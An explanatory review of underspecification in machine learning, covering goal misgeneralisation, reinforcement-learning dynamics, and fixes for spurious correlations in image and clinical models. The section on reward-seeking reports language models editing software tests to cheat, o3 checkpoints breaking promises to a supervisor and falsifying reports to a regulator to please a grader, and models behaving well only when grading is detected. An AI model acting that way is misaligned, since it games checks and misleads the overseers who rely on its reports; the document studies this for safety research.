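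Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions during development. This means keeping models from earlier in training as well as the final one, since the best version for deployment may come before the held-out score peaks. Labelled cases from the intended setting are especially useful for the final choice. With 400 of them, the standard error for a model that is 80% accurate is 2 percentage points. That is small enough to separate the best and worst Camelyon17 models easily, but ranking copies that differ by a fraction of a point would take far more cases.

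## Evidence from language models and agents trained with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use this method in the later stages of training language models, for example to improve their coding. The score, or reward, depends only on behaviour. If two aims lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, and the reward cannot favour either. (An "aim" here is just a regularity in what a model brings about across different situations.)

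*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The coin and the right-hand end are like two features that always occur together in the training data, and moving the coin in some of the training levels would separate them.

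### When the reward is indifferent

A reward that is indifferent between two behaviours can still change how often each occurs. According to the essay *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, training can exaggerate whichever behaviour the model starts with. Suppose a model solves a task by method A 20% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Either method earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. In the simplest version of the training, each option has a number that determines its probability, and this number changes at the rate

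p × (r − average reward),

where p is the option's current probability and r is its reward. A and B beat the average by the same margin, but A occurs twice as often, so its number rises twice as fast. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the model uses A 92.5% of the time and B 6.5%. Two copies that enter this stage with slightly different habits can therefore leave it with very different ones and the same reward.

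### Predicting an agent's goal from its training history

If starting habits matter this much, earlier stages of training should help predict what an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one rewarded object and others on two in succession, and some mazes also contained an object that earned no reward.

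The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair. Although training had not determined what the agents should do with most of these pairs, giving each object a single score for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. The reward was equally ambiguous in both cases, so the difference must have come from how readily the network learned each feature.

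Brown and Young's method for predicting these choices, called latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has the value v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. When the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting w to make success more likely. If a stage with one object runs to completion, the result is

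w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²]·Sᵀφ,

where τ reflects how reliably trained agents reach their goals. Training thus moves the value of the goal to 1/τ and then stops. If one of the goal's features already has a high value, the other has less to gain.

The table below shows the effect for Brown and Young's fitted S and τ, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
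|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first and third agents both end up valuing a red cross at about 1.43, so they would do equally well on their final task. But the first goes mainly for crosses and the third for anything red. Reversing the order of the stages more than doubles the value of the cross. Brown and Young observed the same kinds of effect in the real agents. Goals from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals made it harder for the agents to learn a new feature.

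The full method has 57 adjustable settings, all shared across agents. It predicted the more frequent choice correctly for 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers ignored attempts in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the final stage of training scored 77.3%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 87.1%, so order had a real but small effect overall. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

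These results suggest that an ambiguous reward does not always mean an underspecified pipeline. The reward left the agents' goals open, but the network and the training history together narrowed them enough for a simple model to predict most choices. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much of the remaining variation was due to chance. They also used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit the goals of a language model.

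### When the aim is to satisfy the grader

Unlike a maze agent, a language model can learn that a grader exists, reason about what earns a high score, and aim for that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that pursues the intended goal.

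Adding training examples will not separate these two aims the way moving the coin would, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward on every example. If the grader is perfect, the reward is the same for both aims, so the training is underspecified. If the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeking model scores higher than the one that does what the developers want, and the failure becomes structural.

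The researchers could have stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, but models sometimes treat such statements as a test or a trap. They changed what the models had learned instead. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and the people who use the model prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned from documents with the preferences reversed. If f is a style, such as double quotation marks, and R is how often the model's code has it, then

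grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive gap means the model's answers favor the grader's preference. Other versions of the documents replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. None of the documents showed an AI following anyone's preference, so a model could not produce the gap by imitating them.

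The experiment needed two parties with conflicting preferences, because in early trials where only one party had a preference, the models assumed the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by the fictional law, reasoning that the leadership must want to follow the law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned the same way.

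They also tested two models that the research group Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing software tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style of code, the first model's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. The second model's gap was 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. Redwood had independently judged that the first model had a stronger tendency to cheat.

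The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three styles of code, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so a greater responsiveness to documents in general does not fully explain the growth. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

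The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning from each set of documents. In each set, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
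|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The result was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when its training documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. An ordinary honesty test under those conditions would have made it look much safer than the early checkpoint.

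The evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run is fairly strong, because the late checkpoint differed from the early one in both honesty tests and across several kinds of coding task. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the change, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better, and found that none adequately explained it. But they compared stages of a single run of one model rather than copies trained with different seeds, so the experiment does not show how much reward-seeking varies between models that earn the same reward.

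In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on rewards that a program can verify. Perhaps Olmo's training does not produce reward-seeking. It is also possible that the model did not learn what the documents were meant to teach, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times. They warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

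### What more varied training selects

When training in one environment does not determine an agent's aim, training it in many may remove some unwanted aims but strengthen others. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model initially reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts and otherwise uses a habit that works only in the current environment. Suppose also that training reinforces 10,000 successful attempts. With 10 environments, each local habit receives about 990 reinforcements and reasoning about the grader receives 100. With 1,000 environments, each local habit receives only about 10, but reasoning about the grader still receives 100 because it is the same strategy everywhere. The two are equal at 99 environments. If the model initially reasons about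 the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, they become equal at about 1,000 environments. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is rarer at the start.

By the same arithmetic, any strategy that works everywhere has an advantage, including doing what the developers intend. Varied training should therefore remove habits like running right, but it gives no reason to expect a model to learn to pursue the intended aim rather than the grader's approval. The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare runs with more and less varied training. A proper test would have to measure what makes a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that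 make a trait more common.

### Training good conduct in one area and testing it in another

Some experiments suggest that well-chosen rewards can improve behaviour far beyond the training cases. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

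The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and health advice, with an average improvement of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a more demanding version of the experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The model trained on them did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On a test that tempts models to cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misaligned behaviour rose by 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Another model, trained on conversations that excluded health and science, improved on tests of health advice.

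As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from rewarding the chosen traits, not merely from the added conversations.

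The trained behaviour was also harder to change. On five health tests, a prompt designed to elicit bad medical advice reduced the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning result could be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the rewards for good conduct.

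The error bars in these experiments cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. But models trained on three different selections of conversations all improved, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

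It is harder to say whether the training changed the models' aims. A reward-seeking model that had learned what graders of honesty look for would also improve on many tests of honesty. The resistance to harmful prompts suggests a fairly deep change but does not rule out reward-seeking. Fine-tuning the models on contrasting documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would test this more directly.

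A model's measured alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) also depends on the choice of test. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between different alignment tests. This is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another, much as with the stress tests of BERT.

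Training a model on cases that resemble a test makes its score on that test even less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that such training improved older Claude models' scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It seems that a model can learn general conduct from situations quite unlike the test, and that training on close imitations of the test can fail to teach it.

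### Alignment as generalisation to unseen requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a formal version of testing on requirements that played no part in training. They define a requirement as a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of cases and a limit τ on the acceptable average loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards. If T is a distribution over requirements, the goal is to find a model f that minimises

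P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T [average of ℓ(f, x) over x drawn from D > τ],

which is the probability that the model fails a randomly chosen requirement. A car that fails the requirement for hazards cannot make up for it by driving better on ordinary roads, as it could if a single average covered both.

They also prove how much testing is enough to detect widespread failure. Draw n requirements at random, test the finished model on k new cases for each, and accept it only if its average loss stays within the limit every time. Let ε be the share of requirements that the model may violate by more than a margin γ, and let δ be the acceptable chance of passing a model that violates more. Then it is enough to take

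k = log 2/(2γ²) and n = 2·log(1/δ)/ε,

rounded up, for losses between 0 and 1. With ε and δ at 5% and a margin of 0.1, this means 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the total to about 416,000. A good model may still fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to the limit on some requirements.

This guarantee is useful because it applies to any model, however it was built. But it covers only the requirements that T represents, and somebody has to choose T. The 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used, for example, were not drawn at random from a defined collection, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many requirements a model must meet in training before it will meet new ones. Their training method produces a model that meets the requirements it was trained on, provided that some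 model can meet them all with a margin and that the optimiser can find good enough solutions.

Reward-seeking could also undermine the guarantee, which assumes that the test cases come from the distributions that matter in use. A model that behaves well because it detects a grader could pass all 120 requirements and then behave differently when it detects none. New requirements would expose this only if the test cases gave the model no more sign of grading than real use does.

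### Ambiguous requests

Ambiguity in a request is separate from ambiguity in training. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicate customer records, without saying whether to keep the oldest or the newest. Both readings are reasonable, and the request alone does not settle which one the person meant, even if the training pipeline was perfectly specified.

Generating several answers from one model is a poor way to detect this. If a model keeps the oldest record 95% of the time, ten answers will all agree in about 60% of trials, even though the request is ambiguous. Such agreement shows that one trained model behaves consistently, but not that the pipeline determined the behavior, since a copy trained with another seed might keep the newest record just as consistently. Conversely, one model's answers can vary because it samples words at random, even if every retrained copy would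 vary in the same way.

Højmark and colleagues used ambiguous requests in their measurements. Their programming tasks did not specify a quotation mark style, so a model could follow the grader's supposed preference and still do everything the user had asked. In another of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. A clarifying question could settle which customer record to keep, but it would not have helped here because the request was already clear.

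## Evidence from interventions: do more data or added constraints remove the failure?

Researchers can test what caused a failure by changing the pipeline and seeing whether the failure goes away. If the sample has too few examples of some kind, adding a modest number of them should help. If the cause is underspecification, adding a constraint that selects better predictors should improve stress-test results with little or no drop in the held-out score. If the failure is structural, removing the shortcut behind it should lower that score.

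The kidney-injury model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* scored just as well without the time stamp, so it meets the condition that a constraint should not lower the model's score. But a constrained model must also do better than an unconstrained one when conditions change.

### Building in what clinicians expect

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) constrained a model that predicts whether a man treated for prostate cancer will be alive ten years later. They used the records of 85,432 patients from a national US cancer database, about three-quarters of whom survived. Their XGBoost model combines many small decision trees and is not a neural network, but a small neural network trained for the same task had similar defects.

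The researchers asked five clinicians how each input should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They settled on nine inputs, including age, tumour stage and the blood marker PSA, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. But a model trained on 68,345 patients sometimes predicted a higher chance of survival as tumour stage or PSA rose, even in ranges with plenty of patients. The researchers then trained a model with the nine constraints built in. On 17,087 held-out patients, both models ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77).

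The study drew 300 training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models scored higher than the unconstrained ones because the clinicians' knowledge made up for the lack of data. With larger sets, both scored about the same. Their predictions became more alike as the sets grew but then stopped converging, so adding patients from the same database did not have the same effect as adding the constraint.

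The constraints also had to be correct. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall as the tumour stage rose, the score was significantly worse at every sample size. The data evidently determine the general direction of these effects but leave open the finer shape of the curves, where the clinicians' rules did not worsen the score.

Underspecification predicts this effect on performance. The benefit of the constraint is less certain. The constrained model agrees with the clinicians because the researchers forced it to, and they did not test either model on patients from another period or health system.

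Clinicians did no better than chance at picking out the constrained model when they judged individual predictions instead of stating rules. Six of them compared pairs of models on 216 patients, using charts of the five inputs that had most influenced each prediction, and preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%). Each unit of difference between the two charts raised the odds that they chose it by about 34% (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as a first sign that clinicians' preferences could be used to train such models. In this study, though, the general rules were far more useful than the judgements of single charts, perhaps because a chart for one patient cannot show how the prediction would change at a different tumour stage.

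### Training models to rely on different features

The cancer model's inputs were named quantities, so clinicians could say how each should behave. Nobody can write such rules for the pixels of a photograph. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues instead search for different ways to fit the data and leave the choice among them until later. They use each model's input gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly and so indicates which parts of a picture the model is using. Their method has four steps:

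1. Train several models together on the same labelled images, each from different initial weights.
2. For every image and every pair of models, add the penalty cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂), the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Learn from unlabelled images how realistic images vary. Project each gradient onto those directions of variation, and penalise the model for the distance between the gradient and its projection.
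4. Remove both penalties and train each model further on only the pixels to which it is the most sensitive, filling in the others from different images.

For the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 described earlier, the gradient is (w1, w2). The penalty in step 2 is 0 for the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), which use separate features, and 0.5 for (2, 0) and (1, 1), which both use x1. An image has thousands of pixels, so without step 3 the models could reduce this penalty to 0 by relying on different isolated pixels of the same object. Their gradients would be perpendicular, but they would give the same answers on all realistic images.

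The researchers tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures predicted the label. In each of four test sets, only one did. An ordinary network used a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It scored about 99% on the test set where that digit predicted the label and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the other three. Among eight models trained to differ, the best for each test set scored 99.7% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. The average of these scores, 84.8%, was close to the 85.5% the researchers got by training directly on data from the test conditions. With the penalty in step 2 alone, even 1,024 models reached an average of 71.9%.

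These scores apply only if someone picks the right model for each test. Averaging the models' answers failed completely. The unlabelled images in step 3 included the test images, so the method had access to mismatched collages.

Teney and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and replaced only its last layer on Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark on which models' accuracy at a new hospital varies so much. Retraining that layer in the ordinary way gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of 12 models trained to differ from one another scored 81.6% on average, and further fine-tuning and combining models raised this to 82.5%. The network must already have been extracting useful features that its original last layer did not use.

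The model that did best at one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best at another, and scores on held-out data did not help researchers choose a model for a given hospital. Labeling a few images from the target hospital did help, because the models' accuracy on 1% of that hospital's images (fewer than 1,000 images) had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on all of them. The results also depended heavily on which trained network the researchers started from. A rival method in their comparison scored 86.7%.

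### Choosing among the models with a few labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that includes a step for choosing between classifiers that fit the training data equally well. In the paper's example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a network could learn to classify either the animals or the backgrounds. The label of a single photograph of a cow in a desert would show which was intended.

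The network has one shared body and two or more output layers (heads). Every head learns to label the training images correctly, while training also pushes the heads to give unrelated answers on a set of unlabelled images from the new conditions. A head that always reverses another's answers must be using the same information, so the method minimises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If two heads each label half of the images "cow", their mutual information is highest when they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when they disagree on half of the images that the first head labels "cow" and on half of the rest. A further penalty stops a head from giving every new image the same label.

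The method then ranks the new images by how strongly the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. Lee and colleagues normally use two heads and 16 labels, and in some experiments one label was enough. A few labels are enough because, with two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing heads is right about each disputed image. If the better head is right about 90% of these images, a single random label identifies it 90% of the time, and 16 labels almost always do. If it is right about 70%, the method still picks the wrong head about 5% of the time with 16 labels.

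In tests where the shortcut matched the label in every training image, the method did better with four labels from the new conditions than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. This is good evidence of underspecification, because four labels are too few to teach a network to recognise the objects from scratch. The training set must therefore have contained enough examples to learn the core feature, but nothing that favoured it over the shortcut.

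If the unlabelled images contain no cows in deserts, an animal classifier and a background classifier will agree on all of them, and the method will have no way to separate the two. Teney and colleagues also object that two models could not find the four features in their collages. The method allows more than two heads, and Lee and colleagues trained 20 on a toy problem, but users do not know in advance how many they need.

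Similar searches can show how much ordinary retraining understates the variety of models that reach similar accuracy. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, trained ten networks in the usual way on gene activity in breast tumours. Nine genes were among the 25 most heavily weighted in all ten networks, which might suggest that these genes are essential. They then trained three more networks, one after another, with a penalty for relying on genes that earlier networks had weighted heavily. The three lists of 25 genes had no gene in common, and 49 of the 75 genes had not appeared in any of the ten original lists. Test accuracy was 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, within the range of the original ten.

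The third network's difference came with a different drawback, because it no longer concentrated its weight on a small number of genes. Chak and Anderson suggest that how quickly performance declines as one demands more and more different models could measure how underspecified a pipeline is. They tested the networks only on the same data set, so the result raises the question of which explanation to believe but does not show which network would fail on other data.

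### Features that a network has learned but hardly uses

How much a network needs from new data depends on what it has already learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The researchers varied this share, then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group of images it classified worst.

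| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images could recognise the birds when the background was removed. It had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for each class was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so the balance between the two can be changed without relearning either feature.

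Deep feature reweighting, a remedy for reliance on shortcuts, retrains only a network's last layer, using a small labelled set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The retraining is an ordinary logistic regression, and it works considerably better with images that the network did not see in training than with reused training images. For large networks trained on ImageNet, it took minutes on one graphics processor and reduced their reliance on backgrounds and texture.

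The bird networks had first trained on ImageNet and might have learned to recognise birds there. To check this, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, retraining the last layer came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of picture. So a network may not learn the core feature if a much simpler shortcut works on every training image, and then retraining the last layer is not enough.

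### Changing the mix of examples

Another approach changes the training set but not the training method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proposes a way to choose a small subset of the data without knowing which images contain the shortcut. The method first trains one network to exaggerate the shortcut by giving more weight to examples that are already easy for it. It then trains a second network to learn what the first misses, which pushes the second towards the core feature. Examples that are hard for the first network probably lack the shortcut, so the method selects these first. It fills the remaining places with examples that vary in difficulty for the second network. An ordinary network then trains on only the selected examples.

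The table compares worst-group accuracy after training on all the data and on different selections of a tenth of it. Group labels record whether each image contains the shortcut.

| Benchmark | All the data | Random tenth | Tenth balanced using group labels | Tenth chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
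| Cats and dogs | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| Cars | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on both the amount of training data and the mix. The standard training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 have mismatched backgrounds. A random tenth contains about 24 of these, and using the full set instead raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points. A well-chosen tenth, which can include all 240, scores 11 points higher than the full set even though it leaves out more than 4,000 images. As in the theory of minority examples, the surplus of matching images does harm by making the background a useful shortcut during training.

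Some common ways of trimming a data set make the problem worse. Keeping only the 10% of images with the smallest errors reduced worst-group accuracy to 39.9% on Waterbirds and 0% on the coloured digits, because this discarded the images where the shortcut fails.

If the missing combinations are too rare to collect, a generative model may be able to make them. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, start with images that are easy for an ordinary classifier, since these usually contain the shortcut. A segmentation model outlines the object, and an image generator repaints it as the other class, for example turning a land bird into a water bird while leaving the forest around it. The method discards images in which the change had too little effect on the classifier, then retrains the classifier on the original and generated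 images. It rejected 299 of the 400 dogs repainted as cats, often because the dog in the original was tiny or missing. Without this filter, worst-group accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks.

The table shows how the method compares with last-layer retraining. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Synthetic images added |
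|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% (90.2%) | 92.9% (93.3%) | 93.0% (93.6%) |
| Blond hair | 42.2% (96.0%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 85.8% (87.3%) |
| Cats and dogs | 67.0% (73.9%) | 72.8% (77.5%) | 81.2% (81.3%) |

On the blond-hair task, both remedies roughly doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy, by 4.7 and 8.7 points. Most blond people in these photographs are women, so a person's sex helps predict hair colour in this collection. By the causal test, this failure looks at least partly structural. The drop in average accuracy also depends on the remedy. A method that blends pairs of training images, and needs group labels throughout, reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

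Waterbirds looks more like underspecification. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, training on the full set with balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 90.0%, while average accuracy stayed at about 98%. The averages for cats and dogs cannot settle the question because that test set lacks the shortcut, so its average is not a held-out score in the usual sense.

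### Averaging models and using their disagreement

An engineer who has trained many near-optimal models could also keep them all and average their answers. This helps when the models make unrelated mistakes, but fails when most of them share a shortcut. If six of eight models classify by the background and two by the animal, a majority vote will go by the background for every cow in a desert, whereas labeling one or two such images would be enough to identify the better models. This is why averaging did so badly on the collages.

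Disagreement among the models in the group is still a useful warning, and measuring it requires no labels. If two yes-or-no models disagree on 15% of this month's cases, at least one of them has an error rate of 7.5% or more, by the same reasoning as in Marx and colleagues' limit. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may share a mistake.

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, try to make agreement between models more informative by choosing models that rely on different inputs. They train many models on random subsets of the inputs and keep those that perform about equally well. They then group these models by which inputs influence their predictions and build an ensemble from contrasting ones. A vote near 50% signals that the case may be unlike the training data. If only a few inputs have changed, models that do not use them can still answer correctly. The method improved AUC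 by more than 0.20 in some cases where a large share of the possible models were near-optimal. It applies to tabular data, where dropping a column is easy, rather than to images.

Other researchers treat disagreement as a defect to remove, since a person refused a loan by one model may reasonably object that an equally accurate one would have granted it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly take the two models that disagree most on a labelled validation set. They find the cases where one model's predicted probability is well above the other's, and correct whichever model has the larger error on those cases. The correction is

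z = λ(average outcome − model's average prediction) + (1 − λ)(group's average prediction − model's average prediction),

where λ sets the relative importance of accuracy and agreement. If the model predicts 70% on average for cases where the true rate is 40% and the whole group of models predicts 60%, then λ = 0.5 gives a correction of −20 points. The method keeps the correction only if it reduces the model's error, and then applies it to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same way.

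This procedure, applied to 25 models on each of four data sets about income, reoffending, moving home and travel time, reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to nearly 100%. The change in accuracy relative to the plain average of the models ranged from −0.7% to +2.6%. The best single model, chosen on validation data, also beat that average on three of the four data sets, by 0.4%, 0.4% and 2.6%, and was 0.1% worse on the fourth.

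All these tests used new cases from the same source as the training data. Under a distribution shift, the validation labels no longer justify the corrections, and users can no longer treat disagreement among the models as a warning, because the method has made them agree. An optional step also reverses training labels that contradict a strong consensus among the models, on the assumption that they are errors. Some will be errors, but models that rely on backgrounds could also agree on the wrong label for a correctly labelled cow in a desert. The step could therefore mislabel the examples that last-layer retraining needs.

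Averaging can also make explanations more stable. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights on each of five financial data sets. Explanations of which inputs mattered varied less between ensembles of these networks than between single networks. Stable explanations are useful to a loan applicant, but they may still describe a shortcut that most of the networks share.

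### What each method has to be told

The methods need different kinds of information beyond the labelled training set:

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Removing an input | Which input the model should do without |
| Constraining the cancer model | The direction in which each of nine inputs should act |
| Training models to differ | Unlabelled examples that resemble those met in use, and a way to choose among the models |
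| Diversify and disambiguate | Unlabelled examples from the new conditions, and usually 16 labels |
| Retraining the last layer | A small labelled set in which the shortcut does not predict the label |
| Selecting a tenth of the data | An assumption that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature |
| Adding synthetic images | The kind of object to repaint, and group labels for tuning the settings |
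| Watching for disagreement | No facts about the new conditions, but someone to deal with the flagged cases |

Monitoring disagreement comes closest to working without knowledge of deployment, but it only detects problems and doesn't repair the model. Among the repairs, selecting a tenth of the data requires the least such knowledge. It assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, which was true on four benchmarks already known to contain strong, simple shortcuts. If the core feature were easier to learn, the method would treat it as the shortcut and prioritize the examples that feature predicts worst, including any with wrong labels.

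No method can always pick the right feature from labelled examples alone, because the right feature depends on the task. If one user wants to identify animals and another landscapes, both could supply the same labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and a method that sees only those will fail one of them. General-purpose techniques also depend on the task. Teney and colleagues note that adding rotated copies of the training images may help a network recognise flowers but not traffic signs, whose meaning can depend on which way they point.

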